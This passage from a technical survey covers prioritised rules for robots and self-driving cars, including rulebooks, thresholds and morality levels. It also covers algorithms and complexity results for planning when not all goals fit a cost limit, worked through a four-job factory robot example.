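A designer can also combine points and priorities. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) gives each rule a weight and a priority level. The agent uses the weights to trade off violations within a level, but no number of satisfied rules at a lower level can justify violating a higher one. If refitting the guard is the only job at the top level, the designer doesn't have to decide how many restocked bins it is worth. If the other jobs share the level below, the robot refits the guard and then uses its remaining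 five minutes on the fixture, which earns seven points, rather than the inspection, which earns six.

### Rulebooks and plans that cannot be compared

Rulebooks allow for a supervisor who is certain that the guard comes first but has no opinion about the order of the rest. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced them at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli developed the framework further in IEEE Transactions on Robotics in February 2026.

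A rule r assigns each possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0 that measures how badly x violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a priority relation between them. One rule can rank above another, two rules can have equal rank, or their relation can remain unspecified. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

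In other words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Suppose each of the robot's jobs is a rule with violation 0 if the job is done and 1 if it isn't. The guard ranks above the other three, which have no order among themselves. Doing A and B is then strictly better than doing A and D, because it does worse on the bins but better on the guard, and no rule ranks above the guard to outweigh that. Doing B and C can't be compared with doing A and B, because each plan does one job that the other leaves out and neither job has priority. Both plans therefore remain optimal.

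All five pairs would remain without any priorities, and only the pair A and B would remain with the full order B, A, C, D. Censi and colleagues prove that adding priorities in this way never reverses an existing strict preference. Neither does adding a new rule below all the others, or merging rules of equal rank into a single score, such as a weighted sum. A designer can therefore start with the few priorities that are certain and add more later.

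They illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. The car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or leave the lane by one of two routes. Getting past the obstacle is the most important rule, and taking a short path is the least. Staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from the obstacle fall in between, but aren't ranked against each other. Every way past the obstacle is therefore better than stopping, but squeezing past can't be compared with leaving the lane. If the designer ranks lane keeping above distance, the car squeezes past. If the designer ranks distance higher, the car takes the shorter of the two routes outside the lane.

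Censi and colleagues also prove that the relation between outcomes is a preorder. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z, so preferences can't run in a circle. Comparing plans by counting the rules on which each does better can produce such a circle. Suppose three plans have violations (1,2,3), (2,3,1) and (3,1,2) on three rules. The first plan does better than the second on two of the three rules, the second does better than the third on two, and the third does better than the first on two, so no plan is best.

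The proof for rulebooks works upward through the priorities. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule. Then either x does worse than y on that rule or y does worse than z, and a gain on a higher rule must make up for that loss. If a loss in the other comparison cancels this gain, a gain on a still higher rule must make up for it in turn. Because the rulebook is finite, this process ends at a higher rule on which x does better than z.

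When every rule has its own place in a single ranking, the rulebook reduces to a lexicographic order. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), the journal article showed that, when outcomes are certain, rulebooks generalize both optimization-based control and planning with temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order and timing of events. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on another earlier result, that any rulebook can be extended to a complete ranking without contradicting its preferences. The best choice under the complete ranking is also optimal under the original rulebook, so a planner for lexicographic orders can find one optimal plan for a partly ordered rulebook, though it won't reveal other optimal plans.

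### The case against weights and hard limits

Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, an account of the journal article for general readers, quotes Wongpiromsarn's objections to the usual methods. A weighted sum treats safety as one more factor to trade off, and raising its weight makes the robot more cautious but still leaves safety open to being traded off. The sum also hides the trade-off, so an investigator can't easily see why the robot made its choice.

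The objection about trade-offs is correct for violations that vary by degree. Let v be the difference between two plans on the safety rule. If the plan that is worse on safety is better by 1 on a lower rule, the safety weight must exceed the lower rule's weight divided by v. As v shrinks, the required weight grows without bound, so no fixed weight is enough for every pair of plans. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) avoids this problem by using a series of weighted sums in which the lower weights become negligible. For any two decisions, the sums eventually agree with the priority order, but the point in the series where this happens depends on the decisions. For goals that a plan either achieves or misses, however, the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 give strict priority.

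Hidden trade-offs are partly a problem of presentation. A planner can print each term of the sum, and a supervisor would then see that the robot gave up six points on the guard and gained eight on the bins. But the list doesn't explain why bins should be worth more than a guard. Under a rulebook, the explanation for a strict preference is that somebody ranked one rule above another, and an investigator can check whether the company or lawmakers intended that order.

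Wongpiromsarn also criticizes the division into hard and soft constraints. When a pedestrian steps in front of a moving car, every available maneuver may risk a collision. If avoiding collisions is a hard constraint, the planner can only report that the problem is unsolvable, but the car will still do something. Censi and colleagues therefore don't classify any outcome as infeasible, and they advise designers to consider how to measure unavoidable violations. If a speed-limit rule gives any speeding a violation score of 1, a second over the limit counts the same as an hour. If the rule measures time spent speeding instead, the car will return to the limit as soon as it can. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that can't avoid a collision at least slows down.

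This argument is weaker for the factory robot. The robot can stop, and doing nothing obeys the rule about the shared zone, so making that rule a hard constraint always leaves at least one permitted plan, as long as stopping is safe. But if refitting the guard were a hard goal and a missing part made it impossible, the robot couldn't do its other jobs either. Putting the guard first in a priority order would still allow the robot to do them.

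### When a tiny gain outweighs everything below it

The drawback of strict priority is that any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss on the rules below. Suppose the top rule is to minimize the robot's time in the shared zone, since a person might walk in, and every job takes the robot through that zone. The best plan is then to do nothing. Among the plans that do some work, one with 40 seconds in the zone ranks above one with 41, even if the extra second would let the robot do a second job.

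Wongpiromsarn's paper on risk-aware rulebooks deals with this by adding a threshold to each rule. The violation becomes

max{ρ(r) − γ, 0},

where ρ(r) is the estimated risk of violating rule r, and γ is the highest acceptable level. With a threshold of 60 seconds, all plans that spend up to a minute in the zone count as equally good on that rule, and the lower rules decide between them. Above the threshold, the original problem returns, since 61 seconds still beats 62 whatever else is at stake. The threshold is also a number that someone has to choose, so a ranking of the rules is no longer enough.

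A planner can instead ignore small differences between plans. Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks*, use such a tolerance to shorten the list of plans that a search returns. In their example, violations of 1 and 1.9 on the top rule count as close enough when the tolerance is a factor of two. Using this tolerance to define which plans are preferred would be risky. A violation of 3.6 is within a factor of two of 1.9, and 1.9 is within a factor of two of 1, but 3.6 is not within a factor of two of 1. A series of acceptable differences can therefore add up to an unacceptable one. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it compares every plan with the same number.

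Thresholds can matter as much as the order of the rules. In an example from the same risk-aware paper, a car travels at 15 metres per second toward pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. The rules rank collisions first and lane keeping second. Traffic flow and comfort come last, without an order between them. The car has four options:

- It can keep its speed and lane. The chance that a pedestrian enters the road is 0.1%.
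- It can brake gently. Any collision would be less severe, but some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, and the chance rises to 1%.
- It can brake hard and stop in time.
- It can keep its speed and move one metre sideways, which avoids a collision but breaks the lane rule.

If the designers accept a collision probability of 0.1%, the car keeps its speed and lane. If they accept only a smaller probability, it moves sideways if they consider one metre outside the lane acceptable, and brakes hard if they don't. The car brakes gently if they look only at the worst case, accept the impact of a collision after gentle braking but not one at full speed, and still count leaving the lane as a violation. The order of the rules is the same in all four cases, so a regulator who approves only that order leaves much of the car's behavior undecided. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is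 best in general.

### Ranking a robot's goals against its values

The priorities so far have stayed fixed. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a setting that moves a robot's goals up or down relative to its values. The values sit in levels, Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, with the most important at the top. The robot's goals form a separate set, and a number μ, the "morality level", determines where this set ranks among the values. At μ = 1, the goals rank above all the values. Each increase of 1 in μ moves the goals down one level, so a higher μ means a more moral robot.

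In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move and then wait for them to do so, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, also dangerous. The most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and the next is never to be annoying. The robot has two goals, to reach its destination and to reach it without delay.

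| Morality level | Order | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no danger, no annoyance, goals | ask and wait | ask and wait |
| 2 | no danger, goals, no annoyance | sound the horn | ask and wait |
| 1 | goals, no danger, no annoyance | sound the horn | sound the horn |

At level 3, the robot gives up the goal of arriving without delay but still delivers the blood. A designer could lower the level to 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation. The robot would then use its horn in the corridors, but still not near the operating theatre. Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to levels 2 and 3, because at level 1 its goals would override safety.

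They compare plans level by level, either by checking whether one plan satisfies everything the other does and more, or by counting the satisfied values. If the factory robot's guard is on the top level and the other three jobs are on the next, neither method ranks A and B above or below B and C. The two plans are incomparable under the first method and tied under the second.

The setting is simple to explain to a user because the values at a single level always decide a strict preference, but it assumes one robot in a known environment where actions always have the expected effects. It is also better suited to all-or-nothing values than to values that a plan can satisfy by degrees. The example treats a ten-second delay and a ten-minute delay the same, though the difference matters a good deal when the delivery is blood for surgery. Grandi and colleagues left tests in robot scenarios to future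 work. Their paper shows how a robot could follow a chosen morality level, but not how it should recognize that a delivery is urgent enough to change that level.

### Where the numbers come from, and what happens when they are wrong

A planner needs a source for its utilities, prices, thresholds and priorities. For self-driving cars, Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the main priorities and that developers should settle the rest. Slutsky makes a similar proposal in the university's article. A law could put avoiding harm to people and property first, and let each manufacturer decide whether staying in the lane matters more than staying away from the curb. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) observes that some priorities are similar across states and countries, and suggests filling the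 gaps through empirical studies or by learning from local data.

The lower-priority rules are the safest ones to learn from data. Censi and colleagues argue that a car can learn local habits, such as how much distance to keep from an obstacle, without compromising safety, even if someone has tampered with the data, because the safety rules remain at the top. This follows from strict priority, but only if the safety rules measure the right thing. If the top rule counts only collisions, a car that has learned to pass very close to cyclists still complies with it as long as it doesn't hit one.

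In a factory, the supervisor or production planner will usually have to provide the numbers, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* warns that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often require the designer to put different measures on a common scale. In the robot's utilities, for example, eight points for restocking may be right when the bins are nearly empty but far too many when they are half full.

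Errors in utilities have limited consequences. If each utility is wrong by at most one point, a robot that chooses the wrong plan loses at most one point for every job that appears in one plan but not the other. Any two of the robot's pairs differ by at most four jobs, so it can lose at most four points. Often it loses much less. If inspecting the batch is really worth 7.5 points instead of six, the best plan is C and D with 15.5 points, and the robot's choice of A and D scores half a point less. This limit can be calculated only when the size of the errors is known, and a supervisor who forgot the link between the guard and the fixture may have no idea how far off the utilities are.

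An error in a priority order can have no effect or a very large one. Swapping the inspection (C) and the bins (D) at the bottom of B, A, C, D changes nothing, because the robot has no time for either. Swapping the guard (B) and the bins gives D, A, C, B, so the robot restocks the bins and loads the fixture but leaves the machine without a guard. The order does not limit how bad such an error can be, because it does not show how much more one job matters than another.

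A designer who is unsure about a priority can leave it out of the rulebook and let the planner return several plans. If the rulebook for the four jobs only put the guard on top, the supervisor would choose between two plans. But Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues point out that the number of optimal plans can grow exponentially with the size of the graph the planner searches. A robot with ten minutes to work can't present thousands of plans to a supervisor, so it needs at least a provisional order for the goals nobody has ranked.

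## Computing the best plan when some goals must go

A program can find the best downgraded plan for the four-job robot by checking all 16 sets of jobs. With 20 goals there are more than a million sets, and in most planning tasks a planner has to search for an efficient plan for each set before it can evaluate that set. Researchers have looked for methods that avoid most of these searches and have proved limits on what any method can do.

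### What makes the problem hard

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A computer can solve the problems in the class P in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. For the problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but may need much longer to find one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

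Planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. One reason is that plans can be extremely long. If 20 facts act as the digits of a binary counter, a plan that counts from zero to the highest number takes 1,048,575 steps. Speck proves that oversubscription planning is in the same class. His proof uses a procedure that guesses one action at a time and stores only the current state and the cost so far, so it needs little memory even for a very long plan. Van den Briel and colleagues had already shown that net-benefit planning is PSPACE-complete. So in general, letting a planner drop goals doesn't change planning's complexity class.

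Differences in complexity appear in simpler kinds of task. In *Oversubscription Planning*, Aghighi and Jonsson (2014) restricted the number and type of preconditions and effects that actions may have. Under each restriction, they compared the difficulty of ordinary planning, net-benefit planning, and achieving as many goals as possible. All three were equally hard under most restrictions, but in a few cases ordinary planning is in P while both problems that allow dropped goals are NP-complete.

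In one such case, some pairs of jobs block each other, so once the robot has done one, it can't start the other. A planner can quickly check whether the robot can do every job, because a single blocked pair makes that impossible. Finding the largest set of jobs without a blocked pair is much harder. This is the independent set problem, the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no two connected, and it is NP-complete.

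Aghighi and Jonsson found that net benefit and counting goals have the same complexity in every case where they could determine both. Their counting problem has no cost limit, however, so this result doesn't cover a robot with a deadline.

### Why a cost limit changes the problem

Katz and Mirkis, in *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, did study the cost limit, starting with tasks in which no goal affects any other. Net-benefit planning for these tasks is in P. The planner can consider each goal separately and achieve it if its utility exceeds its cost. Loading the fixture earns seven points for four minutes, so it is worthwhile regardless of what happens to the bins.

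With a cost limit, the same tasks become NP-complete, because each goal uses up resources that another goal may need. This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The four-job robot has this problem, with minutes as weights. Its deadline also removes the advantage of net benefit, because maximizing net benefit within ten minutes is a knapsack problem in which each job is worth its points minus its minutes.

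Dynamic programming, a standard method for solving knapsack problems, fills in a table row by row. In the table below, each row makes one more job available, and each entry is the highest utility the robot can earn in the given number of minutes.

| Jobs available | 3 min | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A, B | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
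| A, B, C | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

To fill in the last entry, the program compares two options. If the robot doesn't restock the bins, it can earn 13 points in ten minutes, as the row above shows. If it does restock them, it earns eight points and has four minutes left, in which the other jobs can earn seven more. The total of 15 is higher, so the robot restocks the bins and loads the fixture.

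The table needs a column for every amount of time. Ten minutes takes only a few columns when measured in minutes, but 600 million when measured in microseconds, even though that number has just nine digits. Katz and Mirkis therefore call the problem *weakly* NP-complete, meaning it is hard only when the numbers are large. A planner can often avoid this by rounding durations to whole minutes or seconds, though this introduces a small error in what fits.

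These results still hold under some kinds of dependence between goals. Suppose every job depends on one shared condition with two values, such as whether a machine is on or off, but not on any other job. The net-benefit problem is then still in P, and the cost-limited problem is still weakly NP-complete. If the shared condition has three values, both problems are NP-complete, and rounding no longer makes the cost-limited one easy.

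*On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* compares oversubscription and net-benefit planning by restricting the numbers instead of the structure, and gets a different result. It uses the OptP classes, which cover problems that ask for the best value among solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time. The expression in brackets limits how many binary digits that value may have. If the cost budget is polynomially bounded in the size L of the task, both kinds of planning fall into OptP[L^O(1)], where the number of digits can grow as a power of L. If all goals are also worth the same and all actions cost the same, oversubscription planning drops to OptP[O(log L)], where the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of L, while net-benefit planning keeps its complexity.

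A program can find a short answer with few yes-or-no questions. With 20 equally valuable goals, the best plan achieves between 0 and 20 of them. A program can find the number in at most five questions by repeatedly asking whether any plan achieves at least k goals, halving the range each time. Each question may still be NP-complete. Giving every job the same utility therefore simplifies the cost-limited problem in one respect, but the designer can no longer specify that the guard matters more than the bins.

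### How close a fast planner can get

A supervisor might accept a plan that achieves nearly as many goals as the best one. But Tan and Grastien (2026) prove in *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the largest achievable number of goals. A 7/8 guarantee means achieving at least 70 goals when the best plan achieves 80. The limit holds even if each action has only one precondition and one effect.

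Their proof translates a logic puzzle into planning. In the puzzle, the solver chooses values for variables to satisfy as many clauses as possible, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the planning task, actions set the values, and each clause becomes a goal that the planner can achieve once one of its three conditions holds. Choosing every value by tossing a coin satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight combinations of three values violates a clause. Johan Håstad had already shown that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP, and the translation means the same limit applies to planning.

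Tan and Grastien also consider two kinds of task in which a planner can decide in polynomial time whether all the goals are achievable. When they aren't, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 94/95 of the largest achievable number of goals, again unless P = NP. 94/95 is only an upper limit, and the true limit can be much lower. In the example with jobs that block each other, a planner that guaranteed any fixed fraction of the largest achievable number would guarantee the same fraction for the independent set problem. Complexity theorists proved in the 1990s that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP.

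All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every task, but a planner may still solve most of the tasks that a factory gives it. Experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

### Turning missed goals into costs

Keyder and Geffner showed how to give a net-benefit task to an ordinary planner that knows nothing about soft goals and only minimizes cost. Like a PDDL3 metric, their translation, or compilation, charges the plan for the goals it misses. It changes the task as follows:

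1. Every original action gets the extra precondition "normal mode", which is true at the start.
2. A new action, *end*, costs nothing and switches the task from normal mode to end mode. No action switches it back.
3. Each soft goal p gets a companion p′, meaning "p is settled". The companion is a hard goal.
4. The action *collect(p)* settles p at no cost. It requires end mode and is available only if p is true.
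5. The action *forgo(p)* also settles p, but costs u(p). It requires end mode and is available only if p is false.

Every companion goal is hard, so the plan has to collect or forgo each soft goal. The *end* action stops a plan from collecting a goal and then undoing it. Without it, the robot could refit the guard, collect the goal, and then take the guard off again to reach something behind it.

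The robot's deadline needs a separate encoding, such as a counter in the state for the minutes remaining. Loading the fixture then requires at least four minutes on the counter and reduces it by four. Plain STRIPS needs seven versions of this action, one for each starting value from ten down to four. The minutes a job takes still count toward the plan's cost.

For example, the robot can load the fixture, inspect the batch, end, collect A, forgo B, collect C and forgo D. The total cost of 21 equals the plan's score under the net-benefit PDDL3 metric.

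| Jobs done | Cost of the work | Cost of missed jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 7 | 6 + 8 | 21 |
| A, D | 10 | 6 + 6 | 22 |
| C, D | 9 | 7 + 6 | 22 |
| A, B | 9 | 6 + 8 | 23 |
| B, C | 8 | 7 + 8 | 23 |
| none | 0 | 7 + 6 + 6 + 8 | 27 |

The cheapest plan is also the plan with the highest net benefit. This holds for every task, because if π′ is the compiled version of plan π, then

c(π′) = c(π) + Σ u(p) over missed goals = Σ u(p) over all goals − net benefit of π.

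The sum over all goals is the same for every plan (27 here), so lowering the compiled cost by one always raises the net benefit by one.

With the counter in place, a small change lets the same compilation handle oversubscription planning. If jobs have zero cost and only use up minutes on the counter, a plan's cost comes only from missed jobs, so the planner picks A and D, the plan with the highest utility. The counter can add a great many states when the limit is large. Speck describes it as an open question whether oversubscription planning can in general be translated into classical planning without such drawbacks.

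The compilation can also handle goals that are worth more together. To represent the three-point bonus for having both the fixture loaded and the guard on, Keyder and Geffner's method adds a free action that becomes available after *end* if both are true. This action produces a new fact, "bonus earned", which the planner treats as a fifth soft goal. A and B then become the best pair, because every other pair loses three points for missing the bonus.

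Aghighi and Jonsson translated net-benefit planning into a task without any costs, so that even a planner that ignores costs can solve it. A counter starts at the sum of all utilities. Each action subtracts its cost, and at the end each achieved goal adds its utility. After that, the planner may lower the counter freely, but it has to finish at exactly the starting value plus K. A plan exists only if a net benefit of at least K is possible. For the robot, the counter starts at 27. Loading the fixture and inspecting the batch gives 27 − 7 + 13 = 33, so the task has a plan for K = 6 but not for K = 7. To find the best plan, the program has to solve the task repeatedly with different values of K. The counter is binary and adds few variables, but Aghighi and Jonsson left experiments to future work.

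### Results from the 2008 planning competition

Keyder and Geffner tested their compilation on tasks from the 2008 International Planning Competition, with 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per task. The competition had a track for finding optimal net-benefit plans, with 180 tasks in six domains. Gamer, which won that track, had solved 71 of the original tasks. HSP*₀, an ordinary optimal planner, solved 78 of the compiled versions.

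The effect varied a good deal between planners. The net-benefit version of HSP* had solved only 49 tasks, mainly because it computed an optimal plan for roughly every subset of the soft goals. Its ordinary versions also used a different search algorithm, so not all of the improvement came from the compilation. Mips-XXL solved 50 tasks, down from 55. The ordinary version of Gamer could run on only three of the domains, where it solved 47 tasks instead of 42.

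The difference was larger for planners that look for good plans without proving them optimal. LAMA, an ordinary planner run on compiled versions of 110 tasks, found the best plan or tied for it on 97 of them, according to the results for each domain (the accompanying text gives 98). The best planner with built-in support for soft goals did so on 34.

Benton and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with an earlier version of the compilation, finding that their planner for soft goals did better than a cost-based planner on compiled tasks. Keyder and Geffner give two explanations. The cost-based planner estimated future costs poorly and produced plans that gave up every soft goal. It also had to consider the *collect* and *forgo* actions in every possible order, which for four goals means 24 orders that all lead to the same result. Keyder and Geffner's newer version fixes one order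 in advance to avoid this repetition.

The first explanation points to a practical weakness of the compilation. A robot can always solve the compiled task by doing nothing and forgoing every job, at a cost of 27, so a planner that stops at the first plan it finds may return that one. The proof of equivalence covers only optimal plans and the ranking between plans, so it doesn't guarantee that such a planner will return a good plan.

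These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the planners and computers are from 2008. The compilation is still in use, and Speck calls it the most common approach to net-benefit planning in practice.

### Choosing the goals before planning

Smith's 2004 paper separates choosing the goals from planning the actions. The program first estimates the resources needed to achieve each goal and to get from one to the next. It uses these estimates to build an orienteering problem, in which a traveller who can go only a limited distance chooses which places to visit for the rewards they offer. The solution suggests which goals to achieve and in what order, and an ordinary planner then works out the actions.

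This improves on adding up separate resource estimates for each goal, because the orienteering problem counts only once a drive that two experiments share. The planner also needs to produce detailed plans for only a few promising sets of goals.

However, the method doesn't guarantee the best plan, because it selects goals using estimates. If an estimate is too low, the chosen goals won't all fit, and the planner can drop another goal when it fails to find a plan. If an estimate is too high, the program leaves out a goal that would have fitted, and later planning doesn't reveal the mistake. Planning for every subset of goals, as the net-benefit version of HSP* roughly did, would avoid both errors but quickly becomes too slow.

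For the four-job robot, selecting goals first works perfectly because the job times are exact and independent. It is less reliable when one action serves several goals, or when achieving one goal undoes the preparation for another.

### Searching over goals and actions together

Benton, Do and Kambhampati search for the best plan and keep the goals it achieves, instead of selecting goals in advance. Their search extends partial plans one action at a time and scores each by the net benefit earned so far plus an estimate of how much further actions could add. To make this estimate, the planner builds a simplified plan that ignores delete effects and removes from it any goals that appear to cost more than they are worth.

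The search is an anytime method, so it can return the best plan found so far if the robot's deadline approaches during planning. However, an interrupted search gives no indication of how much better the optimal plan would be. Even a completed search proves that its plan is optimal only if its estimates never understate what is still possible, and estimates from simplified plans can understate it.

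Heuristic search for oversubscription planning estimates how many points a plan could still earn. Suppose the program has already found the plan that loads the fixture and restocks the bins, for 15 points, and now considers refitting the guard first. Refitting earns six points and leaves five minutes. The fixture and the inspection each fit into that time on their own, so a simple estimate counts both and gives 6 + 7 + 6 = 19. Because 19 is more than 15, the program has to explore this option.

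A tighter estimate assumes the robot can do fractions of jobs. In five minutes, it could inspect the batch and do half the work on the fixture, for 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 points. The total is then at most 15.5, and since the utilities are whole numbers, no real plan that starts with the guard can earn more than 15. The program can therefore skip this option without missing a better plan. An estimate that is never lower than what a real plan can earn is called admissible, and a completed search that uses one is guaranteed to find the best plan.

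Good admissible estimates are hard to obtain for planning tasks in general. A heuristic in classical planning estimates the distance to a known goal, but an oversubscription planner doesn't know in advance which goals it will pursue. According to Speck, Domshlak and Mirkis argue that the problem therefore doesn't reduce to finding a shortest path from one start to one destination.

They built their estimates by solving abstractions, simplified versions of the task small enough to solve exactly, and adding up the results. One abstraction of the robot's task might include only the fixture and the bins, and another only the guard and the inspection. If each gets the full ten minutes, the first gives 15 points and the second 12, but the sum of 27 is not a useful estimate because it counts the same ten minutes twice. The estimate is informative only if the abstractions have to share the ten minutes.

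According to Katz and Mirkis, this work was the first significant improvement in optimal oversubscription planning, almost ten years after Smith's paper. In some cases, the estimates cut the number of states the search explored by a factor of about 1,000.

### Exploring all states at once

Speck and Katz did not use such estimates. Their symbolic search, which Speck describes in his thesis, uses the same compact diagrams as the symbolic conflict analysis. It starts from the initial state and repeatedly computes all states that the actions can reach, in order of cost. It also represents the utility function as diagrams, so it can find the most valuable states in a large set without examining them one by one.

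For the four-job robot, the search would proceed like this:

| Minutes | Jobs done in newly reached states | Best utility so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | 6 |
| 4 | A | 7 |
| 5 | B | 7 |
| 6 | D | 8 |
| 7 | A, C | 13 |
| 8 | B, C | 13 |
| 9 | A, B or C, D | 14 |
| 10 | A, D | 15 |

The search stops when it has explored every state within the limit, or earlier if it reaches a state with the highest utility that the function allows. It always finds a plan with the highest possible utility and, among those plans, one with the lowest cost. Because it explores states in order of cost, it also finds the best result for every shorter deadline. If the supervisor cut the robot's time to nine minutes, the program could go back to C and D without a new search.

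Speck compared this method with several searches that handle states individually. The 1,667 tasks came from 57 domains, and each had a cost limit of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the cost of the best known plan for all the goals. The table shows how many tasks each method solved optimally. The abstraction heuristic here is a newer one, merge-and-shrink.

| Cost limit | Symbolic search | A* without heuristic | A* with abstraction heuristic | Branch and bound without heuristic |
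|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,271 | 1,197 | 1,074 | 1,183 |
| 50% | 990 | 901 | 828 | 893 |
| 75% | 866 | 758 | 734 | 735 |
| 100% | 802 | 668 | 676 | 643 |

Symbolic search solved the most tasks at every limit, and its lead grew as the limit loosened. The abstraction heuristic helped A* only at the 100% limit, where the planner can achieve all the goals. At tighter limits, A* did better without it. Speck's explanation is that a heuristic for this problem seems difficult to make both informative and quick to compute.

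Symbolic search can't represent every set of states as a compact diagram, and in some domains heuristic search solved more tasks. Here it also searches only forwards from the start. In classical planning, a program can search backwards from the goals at the same time until the two searches meet, which often saves a lot of work. In oversubscription planning, any state might be the best final state, so a backward search has no obvious place to begin.

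Even symbolic search, the best method, solved only about half of these tasks at the 75% limit. A planner that must return a plan for every task will have to fall back on an anytime method, whose plans may not be the best.

### Cutting down a plan that has become too expensive

Sometimes a full plan already exists when the limit changes. The robot may have an 18-minute plan for all four jobs when the supervisor announces that the line will restart in 10 minutes. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) studies how to shorten such a plan by deleting actions. The remaining actions must keep their original order, form an executable plan, respect the new limit and achieve as much utility as possible.

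Dropping some goals can be more practical than replacing the whole plan. In space operations, command sequences have to meet strict safety standards, so operators may prefer to skip some tasks rather than upload an unverified sequence. In industry, operators follow established procedures and fixed schedules, so leaving out a task can be simpler than reorganizing the work.

The restriction also makes the problem easier in theory. Del Toro and colleagues prove that the restricted problem is NP-complete, whereas general oversubscription planning is PSPACE-complete. A shortened plan can't have more steps than the original, so a computer can always check it quickly.

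Their method uses integer programming, which maximizes a sum subject to linear inequalities over whole numbers. Each action gets a variable that is 1 if the plan keeps the action and 0 if not. For the four-job robot, the program would be

max 7y_A + 6y_B + 6y_C + 8y_D subject to 4y_A + 5y_B + 3y_C + 6y_D ≤ 10,

with the solution y_A = y_D = 1 and y_B = y_C = 0.

In a real plan, actions depend on each other. Suppose the robot must fetch a wrench before refitting the guard. The program then adds a variable x, which is 1 if the robot has the wrench, and the inequality y_B ≤ x. If the plan drops the trip for the wrench, x is 0, so y_B must be 0 too. If two jobs need the wrench, the program counts that trip only once. Other inequalities ensure that an action's effects hold if the plan keeps the action, and that facts otherwise stay the same.

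The first version of the program had a variable for every fact at every step. The refined version adds a new variable only where an action in the plan changes the fact. In a direct test, this change removed between 86% and 99.5% of the variables, depending on the domain, and made the whole computation 6.3 times faster in the median case.

Del Toro and colleagues tested their method on 266 tasks from 14 domains of the 2011 planning competition. They used an ordinary planner to find a full plan for each task, then set the new cost limit to 25%, 50% or 75% of that plan's cost. Each goal had a utility between 1 and 10. The table shows how many tasks each method solved optimally within 30 minutes, with the integer programs running on a single processor thread.

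| Cost limit | Symbolic search | First integer program | Refined integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 169 | 255 | 266 |
| 50% | 156 | 255 | 266 |
| 75% | 154 | 255 | 266 |

The refined program solved every task, including some with plans of more than 1,000 actions, the longest of which had 3,537. Symbolic search solved none with plans much longer than 450 actions and had particular trouble where goals depended closely on each other. In the elevator domain, it solved four of 20 tasks at the tightest limit and two at the others. Changing the limit did not affect how many tasks the integer programs solved, because it changes only one number in one inequality. A looser limit does, however, give symbolic search more states to explore.

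Del Toro and colleagues tested both methods only on shortening an existing plan. The symbolic planner could only keep or skip each action of the original plan, so it couldn't find a different plan with a higher utility. These results therefore don't show that integer programming is better than symbolic search for oversubscription planning in general. Speck's figures, by contrast, compare ways to search for a new plan.

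Shortening the original plan can yield less utility than making a new one, because some actions may be worthwhile only when there are many goals. Suppose a robot has to make three equally valuable deliveries. It can carry each one by hand in four minutes, or spend five minutes fetching a cart and then two minutes on each delivery. The original plan uses the cart because all three deliveries then take 11 minutes instead of 12. If the limit drops to eight minutes, a robot following the shortened plan still has to fetch the cart and has time for only one delivery. With a new plan, it would skip the cart and make two deliveries by hand. If the limit is four minutes, the robot can make one delivery with a new plan but none with the shortened one.

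Del Toro and colleagues didn't measure how large this loss is in their 14 domains. That would require comparing each shortened plan with the best plan of any kind for the same limit, and finding that best plan is the harder problem that the restriction avoids. The loss also depends on the original plan. If the full plan had used no cart, deleting one delivery would have given the best result within eight minutes.

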